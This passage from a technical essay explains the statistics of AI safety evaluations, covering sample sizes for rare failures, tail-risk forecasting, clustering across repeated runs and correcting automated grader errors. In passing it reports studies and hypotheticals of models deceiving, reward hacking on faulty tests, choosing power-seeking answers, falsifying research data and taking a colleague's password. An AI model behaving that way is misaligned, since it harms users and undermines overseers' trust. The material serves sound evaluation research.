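The 1.645 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent improvement to 5%, and the 0.842 gives 80% power. To tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, the formula requires about 3,679 prompts per model (Kaur's figure), or more than 7,300 in total. Testing a single model against a 1% limit takes far fewer, about 1,950. If up to 12 failures are allowed, a model with a 1% failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time, and a model with a 0.5% rate would pass about 80% of the time.

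In Kaur's simulations, 520 prompts per model give 22.6% power to detect the halving. The worse model would fail about five times on average and the better one two or three times, and chance often obscures or reverses such a small difference. None of the eight suites Kaur examined reached 80% power at these rates, and the largest, with 2,100 questions, reached 59.3%. Zero failures on 520 prompts is therefore good evidence that one model's rate is below 1%, but the same prompts are a poor way to rank two models whose rates are both near 1%.

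Low power is a particular problem for a gate that stops a new model only if it is significantly worse than its predecessor. If the predecessor misbehaved in 0.5% of trials and the new model misbehaves in 1%, such a gate, using 520 prompts per model, would let the new model through about 77% of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be poor evidence that the new model is no worse. Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026) argue in *How Many Samples Do We Need?* that many evaluations of language models are underpowered and that this leads people to overstate improvements. Their software library simulates an evaluation in advance to estimate the smallest difference it could detect.

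When two models have low failure rates and one rate is half the other, 80% power requires enough trials to expect about 37 failures from the worse model and 18 from the better one, almost regardless of the rates. That means 3,679 trials per model at rates of 1% and 0.5%, and about 37,000 at 0.1% and 0.05%.

Running both models on the same prompts can reduce the number needed. Bowyer and colleagues point out that if some prompts are hard for both models, comparing results prompt by prompt partly cancels the effect of that difficulty. In the most favourable case, the worse model fails on every prompt that the better one fails on, plus an equal number of others. Telling a 1% failure rate from 0.5% then takes about 1,300 prompts instead of 3,679. If failures are mostly random and any prompt can produce one, sharing prompts makes almost no difference to the number needed.

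Bowyer and colleagues also favour reporting the probability that one model is worse than the other, which a Bayesian calculation provides. Suppose one model fails five times in 520 prompts and another fails three times in 520. If all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the first model has the higher true failure rate is about 75%. A decision-maker can use this probability to see which way the evidence leans, which a report of "not significant" would hide.

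### Rates too low for a benchmark

For very rare behaviour, the number of trials needed can exceed any budget. Kaur quantifies this by calculating how far a run without failures should shift belief between a failure rate of p and a rate half as high. Each trial without a failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2), which is only slightly below one when p is small. Halving the odds takes 138 such trials when p is 1%, 1,386 when it is 0.1%, and 138,629 when it is 0.001%.

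If a developer can afford at most N trials, and wants a clean run to multiply the odds by τ or less, the lowest rate for which this is possible is about

−ln τ / (N × (1 − r)),

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one. Kaur takes N as 100,000, τ as one half and r as one half, which puts the boundary at about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 trials. Below that rate, no affordable benchmark can provide even this modest amount of reassurance. If a clean run had to cut the odds a hundredfold, the boundary would rise to about one failure in 11,000.

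The result assumes that the trials are roughly independent, the prompts do not adapt to the model's answers, and the definition of a failure stays fixed. A developer could relax the last assumption by having the grader also count milder signs, such as a model drafting a deceptive message and then deleting it. This will find more events and may bring the rate back above the boundary, but the developer then has to show that the milder signs are related to the harm it cares about.

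The budget of 100,000 trials is also an assumption, and it already looks low for short chat replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used automated graders on about 700,000 sampled replies from GPT-5.4 in real use. With that many trials, Kaur's boundary falls to one failure in about 500,000. In a test where each run takes hours and the budget allows only 2,000 runs, it rises to 0.07%, which is not especially rare. The boundary therefore holds only for a given budget, and it rises as trials get slower or more expensive.

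OpenAI's detection threshold was much higher than the rule of three would give. Williams and colleagues wanted to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. A behaviour then has to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average, rather than three. With 700,000 replies, the threshold is 0.0029%, or one in 35,000, compared with 0.0004% under the rule of three. The threshold would be higher if the audit sometimes overlooked a behaviour that appeared ten times.

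Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing none is about 90%. A service that handles a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures on average.

### Forecasting from small tests

One response is to extrapolate from smaller tests. A run of passes doesn't show which of them came close to failing, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, called its elicitation probability. Two queries may both get harmless answers, but one might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. The rate at which the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the test grows can then indicate what would happen with a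 much larger number of queries.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which increases with p but spreads out the very small values. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it. To forecast the worst query among 100,000, they find the score on the line at a share of one in 100,000 and convert it back into a probability.

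In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. The top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the single worst query has one of 10^−4. The exponent therefore shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the share of queries shrinks tenfold. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The forecast is that the worst query in 100,000 would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the worst query in the test.

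The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel type, for which the plotted line becomes straight far enough out in the tail. They support this assumption by checking it against data and by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, but they don't prove that it holds for language models.

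They tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. Using between 100 and 1,000 of these, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining errors must have been very large. An alternative that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, the kind of error that would let a bad model through a gate, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

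Most of those forecasts predicted a proxy, the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This probability takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled each query 100 or more times and counted the answers that contained a key word. The forecasts remained accurate, and three times out of four they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

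In an experiment closer to a propensity evaluation, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities. They used a small test to forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one. Those are the cases in which a developer would need a forecast. The questions were synthetic, and a multiple-choice answer may not match what the model would do as an agent.

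Using only ten points makes the line sensitive to chance. If the developer in the invented example had estimated the worst query's probability as 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4, a factor of three lower, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.3% instead of 1.7%, nearly a factor of six lower. Jones and colleagues don't give error bars for their forecasts, so a developer who used one at a gate wouldn't know how much margin to leave. They also checked the method over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones takes six.

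The more serious risk is that the tail contains something the test has not sampled. Suppose that one task in 50,000 involves an expired password, and that the model nearly always responds by taking a colleague's password. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 98% chance of including no such task, while a million real tasks would include about 20. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores will come from unrelated tasks, and the line through them could look perfectly straight. This could happen even if the test and real queries came from the same distribution, as the method assumes, because the test is too small to be likely to include such rare tasks. A smooth extrapolation is more trustworthy when many small influences push a model towards misbehaving than when one unusual circumstance does.

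Newer methods try to measure small probabilities directly instead of extrapolating them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the unsafe version is 200 times as likely to produce a harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/200 of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 0.01%. This is one of the few ways around Kaur's boundary, because the samples are no longer passive draws from the model under test. The method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers lack. The experiments also used fairly small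 open models that answered single questions without extended reasoning.

Even a precise estimate for one query can be a poor guide to the same request in different words. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

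*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, without needing the model's weights. The method finds the prompts that produce, for example, the worst tenth of responses, generates similar prompts, finds the worst tenth of those, and continues until it reaches the severity of interest. Three stages of one tenth each correspond to a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the paper estimates how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long outputs. Length is a graded measure, so each stage can select more extreme responses than the last. A test that records only whether a model lied would first need a score for how close each response came to lying. The estimates varied substantially with the method used to generate prompts, and the paper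 presents them as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates to expect in deployment.

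## Variation across prompts, repeated runs and training runs

The gate with 1,184 trials and six allowed failures will rarely pass an unsafe model or block a safe one, provided the trials are independent. But developers will seldom write 1,184 scenarios, because it is much less work to write 118 and run the model ten times in each, which gives 1,180 scored runs. A model that takes a colleague's password in one run of a scenario is quite likely to take it again in the next, so ten runs of one scenario provide less information than single runs of ten different scenarios.

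### Where the variation comes from

A model misbehaves far more often in some scenarios than in others. Repeated runs of one scenario also differ, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and one different word early in a task can lead to a different course of action. Training the model again by the same recipe, with only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) changed, would also produce a somewhat different model.

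A release gate is for evaluating one finished model, so differences between scenarios and between repeated runs matter. Differences between training runs mostly don't matter, because users will get this particular model rather than an average of the models its training method could produce. They do matter when testing whether a training method makes models more honest. If a researcher trains one model with each of two methods and runs 10,000 trials on both, they can be nearly certain that the models differ without knowing whether the methods or chance differences between training runs are responsible.

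Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. For n scenarios with m runs each, the variance of the measured failure rate is then

(B + W/m) / n,

where B is the variance of the true failure rate from one scenario to another and W is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. More repeats reduce only the W part, while more scenarios reduce both.

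The intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho), is the share of the total variance that comes from scenarios, B/(B + W). If ρ is 0.3 and the model fails in 1% of runs overall, then after one failure in a scenario, the chance that another run of that scenario fails is about 31%, compared with 1% for a run of a scenario picked at random.

### The design effect

Correlation between runs of the same scenario multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. For 118 scenarios with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,180 runs are equivalent to about 320 independent trials. At a failure rate of 1%, this raises the standard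 error (the typical size of the chance error) from 0.29 to 0.56 percentage points.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but Miller's figures for MGSM, a test of 250 maths problems with ten versions of each in different languages, imply almost the same number. The standard error was 1.88 times as large once Miller accounted for the correlation between versions of the same problem, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. A maths test may be a poor guide to deception, so developers need to estimate the correlation from their own runs. They rarely publish it, and none of the nine public disclosures about frontier models that Kaur examined reported how its trials depended on one another.

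A beta-binomial model shows how this affects the invented gate. It gives each scenario its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 100%), and assumes that runs within a scenario fail independently at that rate. If the developer still allows six failures in 1,180 runs, a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario raises the miss rate from 5% to 23% and the false-alarm rate from 7% to 18%. Both rates rise because failures cluster within scenarios. A model with a 1% failure rate fails in only about five of the 118 scenarios on average, and it can pass if the sample happens to include just one or two scenarios in which it fails. A single scenario can block an acceptable model if the model fails seven of its ten runs.

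The effective sample size describes variance, and Kaur warns against using it in the exact confidence interval as if it were a count of real trials. If the developer sees no failures in 1,180 runs, treating them all as independent gives a 95% upper limit of 0.25% on the failure rate. Substituting the effective sample size of 319 gives 0.93%, while the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.3 gives about 0.59%. The limit that assumes independence would suggest that the model's failure rate is below even the acceptable 0.3%. The beta-binomial limit excludes 1% but leaves 0.3% well inside the interval.

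The developer can't estimate the correlation from an evaluation with no failures, so it has to use a value from earlier models on the same scenarios or assume the worst case, a correlation of 1. In that case, every repeat gives the same result as the first run, and the limit is the one for 118 trials, about 2.5%.

### What counts as one trial

The model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, shows how an unclear unit can make a result ambiguous. According to Kaur, the card reported harmful responses in four cases among 328 test prompts. Counted per prompt, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and users receive individual responses.

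The card did not give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted when any of its five responses was harmful, the total could be anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. Under the invented gate's standard, the low end of that range is acceptable and the high end is not. The card also reported that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which describes intra-cluster correlation in words.

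Adaptive testing makes the unit even larger. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one trial, according to Kaur. A second trial would require starting again with a different operator or seed and no memory of the first attempt. A list of scenarios that looks varied can also contain clusters. If the developer wrote 118 scenarios by filling in 12 templates, the relevant clusters may be the templates.

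### More scenarios or more repeats

The table gives the effective sample size for several ways of spending about the same budget, and for two ways of doubling it.

| Scenarios × runs | Total runs | Effective size, ρ = 0.3 | Effective size, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,180 × 1 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| 236 × 5 | 1,180 | 536 | 983 |
| 118 × 10 | 1,180 | 319 | 814 |
| 59 × 20 | 1,180 | 176 | 605 |
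| 118 × 20 | 2,360 | 352 | 1,210 |
| 236 × 10 | 2,360 | 638 | 1,628 |

With a correlation of 0.3, doubling the repeats on 118 scenarios adds only 33 effective trials, and no number of repeats can raise the total above 393. Doubling the number of scenarios doubles the effective sample size. With a correlation of 0.05, most of the variation is within scenarios, so adding repeats remains worthwhile for longer.

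Repeated runs can still be worthwhile when new scenarios are expensive to write. If writing a scenario costs c times as much as one run, the best number of runs per scenario is about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). When a scenario costs as much as 20 runs, this is about seven if the correlation ρ is 0.3 and about twenty if it is 0.05. In long agentic tasks, one run may cost as much as writing the scenario, and the best number then falls to one or two at a correlation of 0.3 and about four at 0.05.

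The choice also depends on what the developer wants to claim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this in February 2026 as AI 800-3. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance across the wider universe of similar questions. For the fixed set, differences between scenarios are not a source of error, because the developer has tested every scenario the claim covers. In the running example, the standard error for that narrower claim is 0.24 points instead of 0.56, and more repeats reduce it further.

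A claim about a fixed set of prompts is enough for a regression test, which checks whether a model still commits particular known failures. A release gate usually needs a claim that extends beyond the tested prompts. Apollo Research's 10,000 runs of GPT-6 Astra, for example, all used one simulated research task. Another 10,000 runs would make the estimate for that task more precise but wouldn't show how often Astra falsifies data in other kinds of work.

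Two tests with the same average score can need different changes to make their scores more precise. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models scored about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, their results varied more between attempts at the same question and less between questions. Adding questions would do most to make the first score more precise, while repeating each question would help the second score more than it would help the first.

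### Single runs and sampling temperature

Safety benchmarks commonly run each prompt once. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a single run gives the wrong verdict on a prompt. The study put 876 harmful requests to four open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperature settings, which control how random the model's word choices are. Another model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts.

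For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time, three responses matched it 95.1% of the time, and ten matched it 97.8% of the time. Part of that rise comes from the method, because the small samples are drawn from the same 20 responses that define the majority. When Larsen held the temperature fixed, one response matched the majority label of five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one.

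The errors of a benchmark with one run per prompt go in both directions, and its average over many prompts is still an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under those settings, so this doesn't mean its overall rate is wrong by 7.5%. Repeats matter more when the developer wants a verdict on each prompt, for instance to find out which ones to fix. Even then, a majority vote is the wrong summary for a gate. For one request for harmful instructions, 8 of 20 responses complied fully and 9 helped partially. The majority label was "partial", but a user who asks a few times will probably get a fully compliant response.

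Instability also varied widely by topic. Nearly 90% of the 112 requests involving copyright had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. All four models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and most belong to older generations. The test covered refusals of direct requests, and some label changes came from the grader rather than the model. The 92.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how consistently a current agent respects its permissions over a long task.

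Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise, unless the developer wants to study the model at that temperature, because it can turn differences between runs into differences between questions, or bias the score. If a model choosing between a true and a false one-word answer picks the false one 30% of the time, its measured failure rate falls to zero at temperature zero, because it then always picks the likelier word. For rare misbehaviour, the bias would mostly lower the measured rate and produce misses. Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical runs either. In Larsen's study, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same text with all five seeds for only 17.6% of prompts, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware.

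### Intervals that respect clusters

Clustered standard errors correct the confidence interval after the test has been run. When every scenario has the same number of runs, the developer averages the runs within each scenario and calculates the standard error from the spread of those averages, using the number of scenarios as the sample size. This gives about the same result as the ordinary formula if runs of the same scenario are unrelated, and counts each scenario once if they are identical.

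Miller found that accounting for the clustering of questions by passage tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones would have. For rare failures, though, clustered standard errors share the weakness of the normal approximation. If only a handful of scenarios produce any failures, the estimated standard error is very uncertain, and if none do, the confidence interval has zero width.

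An alignment audit from September 2026 shows how much a conclusion can depend on this variation. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether filtering a model's training data would make it behave better. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on four versions of a dataset and audited the resulting models with Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated behavioural audits, which rated how concerning each model's behaviour was from 1 to 10. For each version they ran 1,500 audits, 100 on each of 15 failure modes such as deception and sycophancy. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning averaged 2.82, and the fine-tuned versions averaged between 2.91 and 3.04.

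Scores within a failure mode tended to be similar, so Chen and colleagues recomputed the intervals with a cluster bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws whole failure modes at random, with all their audits, and measures how much the result varies. The intervals became 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide, and the interval for every difference from the untrained model then included zero. For the best filter, the difference was +0.09, with an interval from −0.20 to +0.40.

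That widening means the 1,500 audits gave about as much information as 140 to 220 independent ones. The correlation between audits of the same failure mode is only about 0.06 to 0.10, but with 100 audits per failure mode, even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.10, doubling the audits to 200 per failure mode would add the equivalent of about six independent audits in total.

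Whether failure modes should count as clusters here is debatable. Resampling them treats the 15 as a sample from a longer list, which is appropriate for a claim about misalignment in general. A developer who cares only about these 15 could treat the list as fixed and report a narrower interval, by the same reasoning NIST applies to fixed benchmarks. The interval is hard to interpret unless the developer says whether the list was treated as a sample or as fixed.

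### Comparing models on the same scenarios

One comparison in the audit still showed a difference after accounting for clustering. The best filter scored 0.12 below a version that simply discarded half the data, with a clustered interval from −0.25 to −0.01. Chen and colleagues had run both versions on the same failure modes and starting instructions, so they could compare the scores pair by pair.

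Miller calls the reduction in variance from pairing free because it needs no extra runs. If two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of their difference by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. The standard error must still account for clustering among the paired differences.

Pairing also makes repeats more useful. Suppose two models have true failure rates near 1% that have a correlation of 0.8 across scenarios, with ρ still at 0.3 for each model. Running 118 scenarios ten times each then gives 3.7 times the variance of running 1,180 scenarios once each without pairing, but about 1.7 times the variance with pairing. The ratio is lower because pairing removes most of the differences between scenarios, and repeats reduce the noise that remains.

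Pairing results by scenario only helps with comparisons between models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analysed nearly 30,000 results from 54 models on 1,117 tasks, separates effects that shift all models equally, such as a task's difficulty or the software around the model, from the rest. These shared effects don't affect a ranking of models tested under identical conditions, but they can still change every absolute score. Pairing can therefore help a gate that requires a new model to be no worse than its predecessor, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that the choice of scenarios adds to a gate with a fixed limit of 1%.

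### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the levels of variation together. NIST recommends considering one type, the generalised linear mixed model, which gives each question its own deviation from an overall level, usually on the log-odds scale, and estimates how widely those deviations spread. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses this type of model, with a separate term for each prompt, to analyse repeated runs of the same prompts under different settings. The UK's AI Security Institute has built HiBayES, a Bayesian framework for data with more layers, where repeated runs are grouped by question and questions by subject area. The institute warns that analyses which ignore this structure can overestimate or underestimate what an AI model can do.

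Such models pull extreme results towards the average. In the beta-binomial example with a 1% overall rate and a correlation of 0.3, a scenario with two failures in ten runs gets an estimated failure rate of 16% instead of 20%, and a scenario with none gets 0.19% instead of zero. A developer can then rank scenarios for further testing without treating ten runs without a failure as proof of safety.

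On three benchmarks and 22 models, NIST found that mixed-effects models gave similar estimates of accuracy to simple averages, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which the evaluator can partly check against the data. Checking is hardest when failures are rare. If five scenarios out of 118 produce all the failures, many different curves will fit the data, and they may imply different numbers of dangerous scenarios that the developer has yet to find. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) loosens the assumption about the curve's shape by combining several beta distributions, which can represent a test where most scenarios are harmless and a few nearly always produce failures. The method is meant for repeated tests of one system on a small budget. It can also treat different prompt templates as the units, to estimate how much performance depends on wording,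 provided the new wording still tests the same thing.

### Variation between training runs

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only once on each version of their data. The filter's advantage over discarding half the data therefore rests on a comparison of two models. Another training run might have reversed it, and more audits of the same two models could not rule that out.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the training itself. They trained Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, so that it learned to pass by cheating, and then used a combined score of ten measures to assess misbehaviour outside those problems. They had first trained some of the models on synthetic documents that described such cheating as acceptable, hoping to stop the cheating from spreading into broader misconduct. They ran the reinforcement learning five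 times without the documents and four times with them.

The documents appeared to make things worse. The five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55. A researcher who had trained one model of each kind could have found a difference as small as 0.01 or as large as 0.30. The error bars in the paper's main chart are based on evaluation samples pooled across runs. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that this can understate the variation between runs, so they also analysed the results using one score per run.

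With so few runs, they used a permutation test, which calculates how often a random division of the scores would produce a difference as large as the real one. Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and the actual split was the most extreme, which gives the lowest possible p-value, 1/126, or 0.008. With three runs per method there are only 20 splits, and the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, so even a very large difference between the methods could not meet the usual 5% standard.

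Repeating a full training run of a frontier model is too expensive for most purposes, but a developer can measure how much harmless changes affect the results. For their forecasting benchmark, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on six datasets of ordinary factual questions and recorded how its rate of misaligned answers changed. They counted a later increase as real only if it was statistically significant and larger than a limit based on those changes. They needed the second condition because, with 200 paired questions, a shift of only half a percentage point could be significant. They set the limit so that, on average, no more than 5% of harmless fine-tunes exceeded it in held-out checks.

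Test results may no longer apply after a developer modifies a model, because even a small round of extra training can change its failure rate. If a model fails a release gate and the developer retrains it, a better score on the next test could come from the intended fix, sampling error or random variation between training runs.

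## Errors made by automated graders

The calculations so far treat every verdict as correct. In large tests the verdict usually comes from another language model, which sometimes flags an honest answer or overlooks a lie. If misbehaviour is rare, even a grader that is right 99% of the time can produce more false positives than true positives.

### From transcript to verdict

An automated grader, often called a judge, scores a transcript using a rubric, a written description of the conduct to look for. A cut-off then converts the score into a pass or a failure.

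*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) uses a grading scheme common in research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it misbehave more widely. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and again for alignment with human values. Africa and Mani exclude answers that score below 50 for coherence or are just unrelated code, and they count clear refusals as aligned. Any remaining answer that scores below 30 for alignment is a failure.

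The way a grading scheme counts refusals affects the failure rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) keeps refusals in the total when refusing is the right response, as with a request for a weapon, but drops them when the test compares answers with a known fact. If 100 answers include 50 refusals and 5 failures, the failure rate is 5% with refusals in the total and 10% without them.

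The rubric itself can be wrong. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) audited a test called DeceptionBench in *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on humanlike misalignment. In 27 of the test's 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out the fact that the model was supposed to be hiding. One prompt asked for a summer school flyer and mentioned that "guaranteed overseas internships" could triple applications. Only the grader's instructions stated that no internship existed. A grader that followed those instructions perfectly would record a lie if the model advertised the internships, even though the model had no way of knowing the claim was false.

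DeceptionBench reported 97.1% agreement between its automated grader and humans. Agreement is a weak measure of a grader's accuracy when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, a grader that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human reader 99% of the time.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the measured rate

Two numbers describe a grader better. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of transcripts containing misbehavior that it flags. Specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable transcripts that it does not flag.

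A flag can arise in two ways. The model misbehaves, with probability θ, and the grader catches it, or the model behaves well and the grader flags it anyway. The measured rate p is the sum of the two:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

Suppose the grader in the running example has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The acceptable model misbehaves in 0.3% of trials, so the grader correctly flags 0.27% of trials (0.9 × 0.3%) and falsely flags 0.997% (1% × 99.7%). The measured rate is about 1.27%, above the 1% that the developer considers unacceptable, and only about one flag in five is correct. The unacceptable model's measured rate is 1.89%, about 1.5 times the acceptable model's, although its true rate is about three times as high.

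The table keeps sensitivity at 90% and varies specificity.

| Specificity | Acceptable model (0.3%) measures | Unacceptable model (1%) measures | Real share of the acceptable model's flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.26% | 5.85% | 5% |
| 99% | 1.27% | 1.89% | 21% |
| 99.9% | 0.37% | 1.00% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 0.28% | 0.91% | 96% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that grader errors make the measured rate of misbehaviour too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low when it is above. For a grader with 99% specificity and 90% sensitivity, that point is about 9%. The measured rate is too high below 9% because false flags outnumber missed failures. If a model misbehaves half the time, the same grader would give a rate of 45.5%. Release gates for rare behaviour deal with true rates far below the point where the bias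 changes direction, and specificity matters most there.

The gate with 1,184 trials and six allowed failures would collect about 15 flags on the acceptable model and stop it more than 99% of the time. The developer could raise the limit to allow for false flags, but bringing both error rates back to 5% would take roughly 4,300 trials and a limit of about 66 flags, compared with 1,312 trials for a perfect grader. The developer would also need to know the grader's specificity very precisely. If it were 98.5% instead of 99%, this larger gate would stop the acceptable model about 86% of the time.

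### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With the example's numbers, the formula converts a measured rate of 1.27% back to 0.3%. With real data, it can give a negative rate, which is impossible. If the grader flags 0.9% of trials, fewer than its false flags alone should produce, the formula gives −0.11%, which a developer would report as zero.

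The denominator measures how much better the grader is than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the grader to flag bad outputs more often than good ones, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The example grader has a denominator of 0.89. A grader with the same specificity that catches only 20% of failures has a denominator of 0.19, which multiplies any error in the numerator by more than five.

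Developers never know a grader's error rates exactly. They estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of transcripts that both humans and the grader have labelled. Lee and colleagues include this extra uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here n is the number of trials, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable and misbehaving transcripts in the calibration set. The three terms in the numerator are the sampling error of the test, the uncertainty about specificity and the uncertainty about sensitivity.

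Suppose the grader flags 127 of 10,000 trials. In calibration, it wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 acceptable transcripts and caught 90 of 100 misbehaving ones. If those error rates were exact, the 95% interval for the true failure rate would run from about 0.06% to 0.55%. Including the uncertainty in the error rates widens the interval to between zero and about 1%, which covers the whole gap between the acceptable and unacceptable rates. Almost 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the grader's specificity, so even an unlimited number of trials would reduce the margin of error only from 0.73 to 0.69 percentage points.

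Reading 1,000 randomly chosen trials by hand and finding three failures would give a narrower interval, from 0.06% to 0.87%. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the calibration set only to estimate the grader's error rates and ignores how often the model misbehaved in it. Prediction-powered inference starts from the failure rate that humans found in a random sample and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the grader's flag rates in the full test and in that sample. In the example, this adjustment makes the standard error only about 9% smaller than that of the human estimate alone, because most of the grader's flags are false.

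The choice of method also depends on where the labelled transcripts came from. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the calibration set has a different mix of transcripts from the test set. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the share of failures differs between the two sets, provided the grader has the same false-positive and false-negative rates in both. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the large-sample distribution of the corrected rate, assuming that the two sets are independent.

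*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments that GPT-5.4 had classed as similar or not similar. In a calibration set of 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly classed 3 of the other 94 as similar. The study redrew both error rates at random in each of 10,000 simulations so that the final interval reflected their uncertainty. This calibration set would be far too small for a release gate concerned with rates near 1%, because 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%.

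### Establishing a specificity of 99.9%

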